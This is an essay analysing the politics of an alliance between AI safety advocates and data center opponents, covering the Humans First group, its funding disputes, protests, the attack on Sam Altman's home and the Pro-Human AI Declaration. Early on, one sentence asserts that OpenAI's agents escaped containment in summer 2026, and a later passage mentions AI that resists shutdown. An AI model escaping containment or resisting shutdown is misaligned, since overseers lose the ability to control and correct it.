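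Someone who holds this view can accept every correction in Masley's posts and still oppose a data center, because even five drops of water are too many if you think the product makes life worse. Safety advocates may disagree about AI's benefits, but they can't use better measurements to refute a judgment about how society should use its resources.

The claim that AI can't do much is different, because by late 2026 it is plainly false. OpenAI's agents were capable enough to escape containment that summer. Masley fears that the environmental claims make this mistake harder to correct. People who are sure that a prompt is an outrageous waste tend to dismiss the idea that it does something remarkable, because it is hard to believe both. He has met many people who wouldn't try a chatbot because they thought it was so bad for the environment.

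This disagreement limits what the partners in a joint campaign can say. "Don't waste our water on a toy" would suit the skeptics, but calling AI a toy would undermine a warning about loss of control. "Stop AI before it escapes us" would sound to the skeptics like the companies' own hype. The October walkout in San Francisco mixed the two camps' messages, and a passerby could have left thinking either that AI wastes water for no benefit or that it threatens human survival.

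The two groups may also want different policies. A person who expects the AI bubble to burst can wait for investors to lose patience, and may see a government institute for testing advanced models, which many safety advocates want, as official endorsement of the hype. Impressive results from new models will also strain the alliance, because they make safety advocates' warnings more believable and their partners' dismissals less so.

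They can still agree about systems that are both unreliable and powerful. A hospital that lets an untested program direct patient care is taking a risk, however capable the program is. A joint message that companies are handing important decisions to systems they don't understand would be true, and neither side would have to misstate its views. But it would leave out superintelligence, the main thing many safety advocates want to talk about.

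### Joining without repeating the errors

Supporters of an alliance can reply that advocates don't have to repeat an ally's mistakes, and that correcting one doesn't have to ruin the cause. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google had proposed in Chile could use over a thousand times as much water as the local population. After Masley questioned this, Hao (2025) published a correction and thanked him. A government document had labeled cubic meters as liters, so the comparison was off by a factor of 1,000.

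The corrected figure is still alarming, and the case against the data center never depended on the thousandfold error. If Google had drawn all the water it was allowed, the data center would have used slightly more than all 88,000 or so residents of Cerrillos, although actual use might have been much lower. By then, Google had already halted the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects on the aquifer in light of climate change.

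This reply answers Masley's argument only if the safety group corrects its allies, even when the false number is on a banner at a march it has joined. If it kept quiet for the sake of unity, the audience could assume it agreed. Corrections could annoy the allies, some of whom might prefer a less critical partner.

Supporters make a stronger case when they point to grievances that need no false numbers, such as secrecy. WIRED reports that many companies use nondisclosure agreements to hide even basic information about their projects. According to Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth*, officials in Memphis had to sign them before they could discuss xAI's data center. In Wisconsin, it took a lawsuit to get records of a Microsoft data center's expected water use. The city of The Dalles went to court to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google used,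 and Fortune reports that Google paid for the city's case.

Secrecy also helps explain the bad statistics. Masanet points out that many large operators don't disclose their water use, especially for individual data centers, so analysts often have to estimate it. Companies that withhold this information have little standing to complain when their neighbors believe inaccurate figures.

Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told McCullough that data centers are causing utilities to spend tens of billions of dollars on delivery infrastructure. Utilities generally recover such costs from all their customers. Residents can reasonably object to sharing these costs, or to officials who negotiate a project without telling them, even if their own bills have risen by far less than 267%.

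A safety group could campaign on these grievances without saying anything it knows to be false, which largely answers the credibility argument. Masley believes people would usually accept a data center if they understood all its costs and benefits, so he has good reason to want companies to disclose them. Safety advocates are already asking the same companies to be more open about their models.

Some people doubt that honesty has done safety advocates much good. One reader told Masley that critics invent things about effective altruists anyway, and that it is hard to argue that public debate rewards effective altruists for refusing to mislead people. Masley's own experience supports this doubt. An AI industry group has promoted his work, and he keeps a long disclaimer on his blog to rebut accusations that the industry pays him, according to WIRED. An advocate who publicly corrects an ally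 should expect similar accusations and expect the industry to share the correction.

This is a good reason not to expect praise, but it doesn't show that falsehoods are harmless. The same reader had come to view effective altruism more favorably because of its record of honesty, and thought that record mattered for influencing elites. Safety advocates have had most of their success with elites, and a Senate aide can look up a fact-check in a minute. An advocate who depends on people like that should check a coalition's figures before signing anything, and be prepared to leave if the coalition won't correct the false ones.

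## How allies and funders change the way safety groups are seen

A safety group can lose trust because of its allies or whoever paid for a coalition's leaflets, even if it checks every figure in them. Critics of an alliance expect the AI industry to portray safety advocates as paid agents of a few rich donors, a branch of one political party, or people who inspire violence. Humans First, which organized the July protests against data centers, faced accusations about its funding and politics within weeks of its launch.

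### Why officials care who paid

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign organized and paid for from above as spontaneous public feeling. Leicht argues that safety advocates who try to build a movement will damage the public support they already have. A politician who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about how many other voters feel the same way. The 5,000 are much weaker evidence of wider anger if a donor paid organizers to find them.

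Calls to a senator's office are weaker evidence of public anger when a well-funded group could have organized them. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a senator thinks voters are equally likely to be angry about AI or indifferent to it, and then the office gets a large number of calls. If angry voters would produce that many calls 80% of the time and indifferent voters only 8% of the time, anger is now ten times as likely as indifference. But if a well-funded group has organizers in the state who could produce the same calls 90% of the time when voters are angry and 50% of the time when they aren't, anger is less than twice as likely as indifference.

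Leicht thinks the Senate voted down the ban on state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the opposition was genuine and the ban's supporters had no good answer to it. If safety donors had spent the previous year organizing the populist right, the supporters could have blamed the opposition on them. Leicht also reports that senior Trump administration officials already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the main funders. Once these officials learn the same funders are paying for a movement, they may dismiss ordinary voters too.

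This is less of a problem for opponents of data centers, because officials can see public opposition in several polls and in November's results, when voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures. But nobody has held a vote on loss of control, and the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI. Officials have to judge whether voters care about these risks partly by which groups turn up, so an accusation of astroturfing would hurt safety advocates more than their possible allies.

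### Who started Humans First

Humans First grew out of talks in summer 2025 between the leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast. Allen doesn't expect AI to destroy humanity but thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on. In January 2026, CAIS's managing director, Oliver Zhang, and his colleague Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group in California, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

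It was originally nonpartisan, with a left wing and a right wing. Alex McCoy, who has argued for allying with people worried about jobs and data centers, led the left. People at CAIS asked around for someone for the right wing, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer.

Kremer was an early leader of the Tea Party, the populist conservative movement that began in 2009, and later founded several groups supporting Donald Trump. She helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, although she didn't take part in the attack. Steinhauser valued her ability to bring ordinary people to a protest, an ability that safety advocates mostly lack.

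In March, Humans First held a meeting in a Manhattan church. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* put the audience at close to 75 people. Half an hour in, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay on X that portrayed the group as a front for a pro-censorship movement. His post got more than 21 million views.

A month later, Humans First gave up on being nonpartisan. It became a conservative organization with Kremer as its chair, and its left wing began to form a separate group. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that Kremer liked the original plan in theory but decided it "just wasn't going to work". She explained that the left and right use different words and organize differently, and that activists won't follow leaders they don't trust. In Transformer's view, attacks on the group's funding also played a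 significant part. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left, and McCoy eventually left too.

### What is known about the money

In the essay Sacks shared, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argues that effective altruists, whose donors conservatives distrust, set up Humans First to sell AI regulation to the right under a populist label. Other conservative outlets followed. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, pointed to staff who had worked for the Sunrise Movement and for Kamala Harris's campaign. Curtis (2026) made a similar charge in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, five days after the July protests.

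These articles mix facts that Humans First admits with guesses about its motives.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| CAIS staff founded the group | Transformer and The Dossier name the same two people |
| CAIS incubated the group and lent it money | An organizer confirmed this to NBC News; Kremer later told Transformer that the group hadn't repaid the loan and wouldn't give its size |
| Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's money helped pay for CAIS | Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, which he backs, had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024 |
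| Moskovitz pays for Humans First | Kremer denies it, and the known connection runs only through CAIS |
| The group used organizing software meant for progressives | Berrien cites the group's own privacy policy |
| The group exists to censor conservatives | Schachtel asserts this but cites no proposal by the group to restrict speech |
| Photos of its protesters were AI-generated | A political consultant said so on X, apparently wrongly |

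The Washington Examiner slightly overstates the link when it says that the group's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. The documented link is indirect, since Open Philanthropy gave CAIS a grant and CAIS then lent the group money. Kremer says Moskovitz hadn't given CAIS anything for several years and that she doesn't know him. Still, an organization that has received $10 million can more easily afford to make a loan, so critics have some reason to connect the two. Transformer discloses that it also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, but The Dossier, which is hostile to everyone involved, gives much the same account of the founding as Transformer does.

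Humans First answered the accusations mainly by defending its leaders' independence. Kremer said she had never heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier and was "not for sale". Allen told NBC News that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. CAIS denied that effective altruists were behind the project and said the less influence they had on AI safety, the better.

None of this shows who is paying now. Humans First didn't answer when Transformer asked about other funders. Its organizers were open about CAIS when reporters asked, but Schachtel complained that its website didn't mention the founders. A group that published the size of the loan and the names of its large donors would still get hostile coverage, but reporters would have less to reveal.

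### The protests of July 18

In June, Kremer announced a national day of protest against data centers "and the dangerous AI systems being built within them". According to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, the website for the rallies listed the dangers as secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. People who work on catastrophic risk founded the group, but within six months it was advertising its biggest event with a list in which only national security was close to that subject.

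The protest plan began with 13 locations and had grown to 142 protests in 42 states by July 18, including 18 in Texas (Reuters, *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states*, 2026). But the individual protests were small. About a dozen people came in both Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in California's Imperial County, where it was over 100 degrees. Steidler, in *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, counted 12 to 15 in Charles Town, West Virginia. Transformer's reporter saw more than 30 in Kenilworth, New Jersey, despite wildfire smoke and a flood.

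Nobody had a national total. If those five protests were typical, about 3,300 people took part nationwide, though reporters may have picked livelier or more convenient places. Some local organizers told Reuters that attendance was lower than they expected, while the group's spokesman was "thrilled". The turnout was larger than any safety group has managed, but the Tea Party comparison looks premature.

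The small crowds are some evidence against astroturfing, since a donor paying for fake protests would presumably want larger crowds. The account from Kenilworth is stronger evidence. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize that protest, had already been fighting a data center planned by CoreWeave. She learned on the day of the protest that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. Hardly any of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew more about Humans First than its name, and they included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes the same protesters chanting "We want water, not AI!"

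Steidler, who supports data centers, saw a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate in Charles Town and concluded there was no evidence Humans First was conservative. That is a fair criticism of the group's branding, but the T-shirt also suggests that the group didn't choose who came.

So the anger was real, and safety money helped fund an outlet for it. But if the protesters barely knew who had called the protest, CAIS can't tell a senator that they came to demand safer AI.

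### The fear of becoming a party cause

Many safety advocates fear repeating the history of climate policy, which became a Democratic cause and then stalled in Congress. They worry that if Bernie Sanders is the most famous supporter of a data center moratorium, Republicans will come to see all AI regulation as socialism. Any federal law passed before January 2029 needs either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, so losing Republican support would probably delay federal regulation until then.

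Safety advocates already have trouble with both parties. According to Transformer, a former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, and that the left in Washington thinks they are the devil.

Allies on the right create the opposite problem. Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives emailed Spaziani because they feared that Humans First also stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. Spitfire News, which covered the church meeting in March, objected that progressives who help pass a federal AI law now would be giving the Trump administration the power to enforce it. Humans First was also supporting a Florida bill that would require parents' permission for children to use companion chatbots. Enforcing it would probably mean checking adults' identities too, yet almost everyone in the church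 had just raised a hand to say they feared mass surveillance.

The Future of Life Institute sees the strange mix of allies as a strength. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders fighting for the same thing. This range makes it hard to call AI safety a left-wing or right-wing plot. But voters usually hear from one of these figures at a time, and someone who hears about AI only from Sanders won't know that Bannon agrees.

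Voters haven't divided by party as advocates fear, but Democrats and Republicans differ more on data centers than on AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In a later poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails. In Heatmap's August 2026 survey, more voters in each party opposed local data centers than supported them. The gaps between opposition and support imply that the share opposed was about 16 points higher among Democrats, assuming each party had the same share of undecided voters.

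The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions at different times. If it holds, a safety group that joins the data center campaign is moving from an issue where the two parties' voters nearly agree to one where they differ somewhat more. They are still on the same side, and the gap is much smaller than on most issues Congress debates.

Politicians are less united than their voters. Trump supports the buildout. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) describes Republicans who in June wanted the FBI to look for Chinese influence behind the opposition, even though Republicans led 55% of it. In November, Democrats who had campaigned against data centers won a Senate seat in Ohio and the governorship of Texas. Republicans could compete for those voters, as Greg Abbott tried to do by freezing approvals in Texas,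 or decide that the issue belongs to the Democrats.

Kremer is listed as a member of the Republican National Committee, and in September she led an "AI Data Center Revolt" bus tour through states with close midterm races. In *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, Talcott (2026) expected the tour to cause trouble for Republican candidates caught between the president and their voters.

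But Kremer and some other July organizers told Reuters that they opposed moratoriums like New York's. They asked for transparency, protection of natural resources, well-paid union jobs and a way to punish developers who break promises. Opponents of data centers seem to be dividing more over the remedy than over the complaint. A safety group that endorses a moratorium may therefore lose the support of people on the right who dislike data centers as much as Sanders does.

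Demands about AI models may be easier to keep out of party politics. In May, Humans First organized a letter to the White House from more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports that they asked for a mandatory government review of the most powerful models before release. Sanders's Moratorium Act contains a similar requirement. Safety advocates also want this kind of review, and the right-wing half of the coalition requested it without raising local complaints about water.

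Some safety advocates conclude that they should spend less time on the left, which is already sympathetic, and more on Republicans. They point out that populists like Sanders are gaining influence among Democrats, while Bannon's allies have much less power over Republican officeholders on this issue. Public First Action instead supports both parties through separate political committees, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). This makes it harder to tie the group to one party, but critics can still say that its money comes from an AI company, since Anthropic gave a quarter of it.

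### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer published these details later that month, before any court had ruled on the allegations.

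The suspect had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages over the previous couple of years on PauseAI's Discord server, which anyone can join. PauseAI responded that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people over a shooting at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

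The suspect's 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat room don't make the group responsible for what the suspect may have done. But the suspect wrote about the same danger that PauseAI warns about, and if enough people hear that a few companies may kill everyone, one of them may decide that arson is a proportionate response. This problem didn't come from an alliance with opponents of data centers, so avoiding one wouldn't solve it.

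The reactions to the attack are more relevant to an alliance. Safety advocates quickly condemned it, while many people outside their circles were delighted. Some Instagram users, under what looked like their full names, asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. They seemed angry at rich executives, not afraid of superintelligence. A safety group that joined a broad movement against AI companies would have to answer for supporters who find a firebombing funny, because the movement would draw on the same anger.

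Transformer argues the opposite, that organizing gives angry people a better alternative to violence. Its example is the climate movement, which told people for decades that their survival was at stake, yet attacks on oil executives did not rise to match. That is reassuring, but it is only one movement, and climate activists rarely claimed that a few named people would end the world within ten years.

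### Why CAIS parted with John Sherman

CAIS had already had to decide how much angry language it could tolerate. It hired John Sherman, who explains extinction risk to general audiences, as its director of public engagement. Clips then emerged of a podcast in which Sherman said the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". A little over two weeks after hiring him, CAIS parted ways with Sherman and said such statements didn't reflect its values.

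Sherman said he regretted the words. He explained that he had meant the public would reasonably want to shut the work down on learning that AI companies were risking people's lives. There is no evidence that anyone acted on his remark, which he made before the attack on Altman's home.

CAIS could end the association quickly because Sherman was an employee. A coalition can't dismiss a partner's members, let alone its sympathizers on Instagram. CAIS was less cautious later, when it helped launch a group whose best-known figure, Kremer, organized the January 6 rally. Kremer didn't join the attack on the Capitol, and CAIS may have judged that her audience was worth the association. But someone who hears about both episodes could reasonably wonder what standard CAIS applies.

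### When radicals help moderates

Radical groups can help moderate ones. This radical flank effect can work through public opinion as well as bargaining, if a moderate group looks more reasonable beside one that is blocking traffic.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group changes how people see a moderate group in the same movement. Their two online experiments, published in 2022, had 2,772 participants in total. One was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group, which varied in how radical it was. When the second group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

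In a study published in 2024, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate organization, and to support it more. Overall, support for Friends of the Earth rose by only about three percentage points.

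The experiments isolate cause better, but participants were reacting to short descriptions of groups they had no history with. The British study involved real protesters and motorists but had no comparison group that missed the protest. A United Nations climate summit was also in the news that month, which could have raised support for environmental groups generally. Together, the studies make it plausible that a disruptive group can help a moderate one a little.

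The two studies don't suggest that safety advocates would gain from a more extreme demand, such as a ban on all AI, because the effect in the experiments came from tactics, not goals. They also don't suggest that the attack on Altman's home helped anyone. Neither study measured what happens when a suspect in an attempted attack on a particular person turns out to have visited a moderate group's chat room.

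If moderates look better by contrast with radicals, the effect seems to depend on people seeing two separate groups. The experiments presented the factions separately from the start, and Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil had different names, histories and methods. When a safety institute and a disruptive protest group campaign as one coalition, the public may see a single group that blocks roads. Leicht reads the research the same way. He doubts that AI safety could benefit, because the same donors would probably fund both the protesters and the policy experts, and opponents would say so.

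Whether shared funding destroys the contrast probably depends on the audience. The protesters in Kenilworth hadn't looked up who founded Humans First, and most voters won't either, so they might still see a protest group and a research institute as unrelated. Officials who trace the funding will see the connection. A safety organization could thus gain some public sympathy from the presence of a noisy protest group but lose access to the people it lobbies. That would leave groups that depend on experts and officials worse off.

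A research institute can't expect a flank effect from most of the local opposition, because most of it isn't radical. Standing beside a farmer who politely opposes a data center in Nebraska doesn't make the institute look more moderate.

### Whether staying out would help

Supporters of an alliance reply that opponents will attack safety advocates over money and motives whatever they do. The attacks on CAIS support this. Two years before Humans First held its meeting in Manhattan, critics on the left told Politico that CAIS and similar groups were a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies. The groups disputed the charge, which Spitfire News recalled in March. Critics on the right have accused CAIS of plotting against the AI industry.

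Humans First dropped its left wing to satisfy its conservative critics, but the critics became angrier. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed campaigns about AI risk as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money", but he backs a pro-data-center organization that Moore calls a dark money group.

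Opponents of data centers get the same treatment even when safety advocates aren't involved. Some commentators have asked for an FBI investigation and present the backlash as a Chinese operation. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, finds that the evidence mostly consists of ineffective bot farms, negative coverage in Chinese state media, and a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party who funds fringe American groups. Masley has little reason to favor these opponents, since he has spent more effort than almost anyone correcting their claims about water.

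These attacks show that safety advocates will face accusations even if they stay out of an alliance. Their allies can still make a difference, though, because some accusations persuade more people than others. Sacks's post was damaging partly because the founders' jobs were publicly documented and the loan was real. The claim about AI-generated protesters was easier to dismiss. An alliance also exposes safety groups to accusations they wouldn't otherwise face, such as doing China's work or associating with election deniers.

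Opponents of data centers could also lose influence, much of which comes from county commissioners seeing that they are unpaid neighbors. If a national group that has ever taken a billionaire's money adopts their cause, the developer can shift attention to the group and its funding. Spaziani organized her protest to stop CoreWeave, but journalists kept asking her about Amy Kremer.

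## Forms of alliance, from silence to a shared organization

The risks of an alliance depend on how much the partners share. A safety group that signs a letter with a teachers' union lends the union its name once. If the two pooled their money and members, the safety group would also take on the union's internal disputes and critics. The table compares five forms of alliance, from loosest to tightest.

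| Form | What the partners share | What it gains | How it fails | What leaving takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not opposing one another | Nothing | No effort wasted on fighting each other | Silence looks like agreement | Speaking up |
| Working in parallel | A target | Pressure from groups with visibly separate motives | Opponents satisfy one group and ignore the rest | Ending one's own campaign |
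| Joint statement | Names and principles | Proof of breadth | Nobody acts on it | Withdrawing a signature |
| Joint bill | Specific legal demands | A chance of binding rules | Lawmakers drop the safety rule and pass the rest | Opposing a bill one used to praise |
| Shared organization | Name, money, staff and members | Speed, and leaders who can bargain | Capture, paralysis or a split | Giving up staff, donors and mailing lists |

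### Silence and parallel campaigns

Silence is sometimes the best choice, especially when possible allies are fighting each other. In late 2026 Congress took up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill to speed up permits for pipelines, power lines and other infrastructure. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Newsweek report, lists labor unions and big technology companies among the bill's supporters. The Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council lobbied against it, and much of the opposition concerned its data center provisions. On December 1, 46 House Democrats helped Republicans send the bill to President Trump, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026).

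A safety group that wanted to work with both unions and environmentalists would have angered one of them by taking a side. The bill left governors free to restrict data centers, so the group would have given up little by keeping quiet. But silence also gains a group little, because backers of a moratorium have no reason to add a testing requirement for someone who has merely not criticized them.

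Groups working in parallel seek the same result under their own names and for their own reasons. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions answered "Hard no" in a joint statement, AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, objecting that the bill would enrich AI companies at workers' expense. In July, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), which represents more than 240 organizations, asked a House Democratic commission to keep any override of state laws out of AI legislation.

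None of these groups had to accept the others' reasons. St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that by mid-September, Congress was still debating AI regulation and expected no vote soon. The objections may have contributed to the delay, though most bills in Congress fail anyway.

Parallel campaigns are better at stopping a bill than at passing one, because groups that don't negotiate with each other leave the bill's contents to its sponsors. A sponsor can also make a separate deal with one of them, as Ted Cruz nearly did with Marsha Blackburn in 2025.

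### Separate organizations for separate constituencies

Anton Leicht, who opposes building a mass movement for AI safety, would rely almost entirely on parallel work. He proposes narrow organizations that each speak for one constituency about the AI issue it already cares about, such as jobs for workers or copyright for artists. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

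Leicht expects such groups to resist capture because their purpose is too specific to redefine. He also thinks they would do less damage to safety researchers' reputations. If an artists' group says something foolish about AI, critics can't easily blame a safety institute, since the group never claimed to be about safety. The organizations could still support the same bill when their interests aligned, and politicians who voted for it could point to several constituencies that wanted it.

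The plan protects safety advocates' reputations better than their demands. An artists' group that wins payment for its members has done its job, even if the companies go on to train a dangerous model. Encode avoids this problem because it also works on catastrophic risk, and it co-sponsored SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill. But that is unusual for a constituency group, and safety advocates can't expect a typical artists' association to do the same.

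Funding is another difficulty. If the donors who pay for safety research also set up separate groups for young people, artists and workers, a hostile journalist can trace the grants as easily as for a single movement. A union funded by its members' dues is much harder to dismiss as a front. Leicht's argument therefore supports cooperating with existing organizations more strongly than founding new ones.

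### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The most prominent joint statement so far is the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which the Future of Life Institute organized. According to the institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the coalition wrote the text in several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. About 90 people attended the New Orleans meeting in January. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that they didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room.

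The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. One of its directors, Emilia Javorsky, told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate similar events because of their size and funding. The attendees agreed more than they expected to, and even the least popular position won 94% approval.

The declaration's 33 principles come under five headings. The first is about keeping AI under human control, and the others deal with concentrated power, family life and childhood, personal liberty, and the legal responsibility of AI companies.

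Safety advocates got much of what they wanted under the first heading of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The joint statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It also calls for off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on designing AI that can replicate itself or resist shutdown. Its requirement that some highly autonomous systems be independently reviewed before development is stronger than that of the joint bill, the Moratorium Act, which requires approval only before release.

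The declaration doesn't mention data centers, electricity or water, which probably made it easier for some organizations to sign. PauseAI, ControlAI, Encode and Humans First signed it, as did the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the AFL-CIO itself. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed as individuals.

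By December 2026 the list had about 300 organizations, including a photography business and a travel agency. It didn't include Food & Water Watch, the Sierra Club, National Nurses United or the big construction unions. These groups may have declined, or nobody may have asked them. The declaration united safety advocates with teachers, actors and churches, but not with the main organizations on either side of the data center dispute. It shows that a broad alliance about AI is possible, but it is much weaker evidence for an alliance against the buildout.

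Signing also committed organizations to very little. In the version ratified in New Orleans, signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* attributes the preamble to the institute alone. Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

Signatories' later behavior fits these loose terms. The American Federation of Teachers is partnering with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In March, the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence, but in September it declined to endorse Sanders's bill to ban it. That didn't break a promise, because a group can support a principle and dislike a particular bill. But a senator can't tell from the list of signatures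 how many organizations would fight for a ban.

Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, gave Nguyen the best argument for signing anyway. The union could push for child safety on its own, but lawmakers would feel more pressure if it joined forces with other unions, religious groups and people from the other party. She sees a statement of principles as the place to start. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) also gives politicians some encouragement, with 69% of likely voters agreeing with the principle on superintelligence and 9% disagreeing. But respondents agreed with every principle by similar margins, so the poll doesn't show that they care about superintelligence in particular.

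### What the signatories did next

The declaration led to some further cooperation, though not among all the signatories. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the permanent Pro-Human AI Coalition on September 15. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded it, and the institute sits on its steering committee. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages and help design safer AI systems, among other projects. It describes its members as organizations in technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research, without mentioning labor or religion, the two constituencies that made the declaration unusual.

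Ekō, an online campaigning group, has been collecting signatures for its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, and aims for one million. Another version, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, says that AI is "increasing our energy and healthcare bills", although the declaration itself mentions neither. The principles are the same, but some people may now be signing because of their electricity bills. If enough do, safety advocates won't be able to present the total as a count of people worried about superintelligence.

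A narrower statement avoids some of these problems. ARI's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework* (2026) describes one from September, in which 28 organizations from across the political spectrum asked the White House to publish its AI framework. The request is modest but unambiguous, and everyone who signed will be able to tell whether the White House agreed to it.

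### Bills and shared organizations

Groups that agree on a principle often disagree once it is written into a bill. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, complained in June that Governor Newsom's order on AI offered "just more research, and what we need is action". But Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that she didn't support the Moratorium Act. A safety group that endorses the act has to accept all eight of its conditions.

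Leaving an alliance is also harder once a group has endorsed a bill. Suppose a committee removes the safety rule and keeps everything else. The safety group can stay and help pass a bill that no longer does what it wanted, or it can campaign against its former partners while opponents quote its earlier praise. It would be in a better position if it had announced at the start which provision its support depended on, because its partners would then know that trading that provision away meant losing its support.

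A shared organization can move faster than a coalition because it doesn't have to consult a dozen boards. Its leaders can also promise to end a campaign in return for a concession, but agreeing on what to promise is difficult. The AFL-CIO has been a shared organization for decades, and its unions still can't agree about data centers. In August 2026 Don Slaiman, an official of an electricians' local in the Washington area, defended data centers in *The New York Times*. Tyler Turner, the president of the office workers' union, replied in *The Guardian* that labor should unite against them. Mills Rodrigo argues that labor can't make use of public anger at data centers unless its unions reach agreement or it defies some of the most powerful ones. A new organization of electricians, environmentalists and safety advocates would start with the same disagreement and much less experience of working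 together despite it.

A split also does more damage when people share an organization. Only one side can keep the name, the donors and the mailing list, as the left wing of Humans First found when the group became conservative. The Pro-Human AI Coalition falls between a statement and a merger. It has its own chief executive and steering committee, but its members remain separate organizations, so a member that disagreed with the coalition's direction could probably leave without losing much.

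### Adding a safety clause to a local ban

Someone on LessWrong has suggested an easier way to bring AI safety into the data center fight. Safety advocates would ask a friendly county commissioner who is drafting a data center ban to add a clause barring AI companies from offering untested models in the county. The author expects the companies to challenge the clause but doesn't mind, because a public argument would make people think about what an untested model is. Advocates could do the same with a state ballot measure, which would put the idea in front of many voters even if it lost.

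A court would probably strike down the clause. Counties have only the powers their states give them. Zoning lets them control the use of land, but a model that residents use over the internet may not occupy any land in the county. Some states rule out such clauses more directly. California's 2025 law on frontier AI bars cities and counties from adopting new rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk. Companies could also argue that the county was interfering with interstate commerce.

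The federal government is hostile to such rules too. Civil rights groups objected to the White House's December 2025 executive order on AI as an attempt to stop state and local governments from protecting their residents, according to the Lawyers' Committee (2025). An executive order can't simply repeal a county ordinance, but this one shows that a county might face opposition from the federal government as well as the companies.

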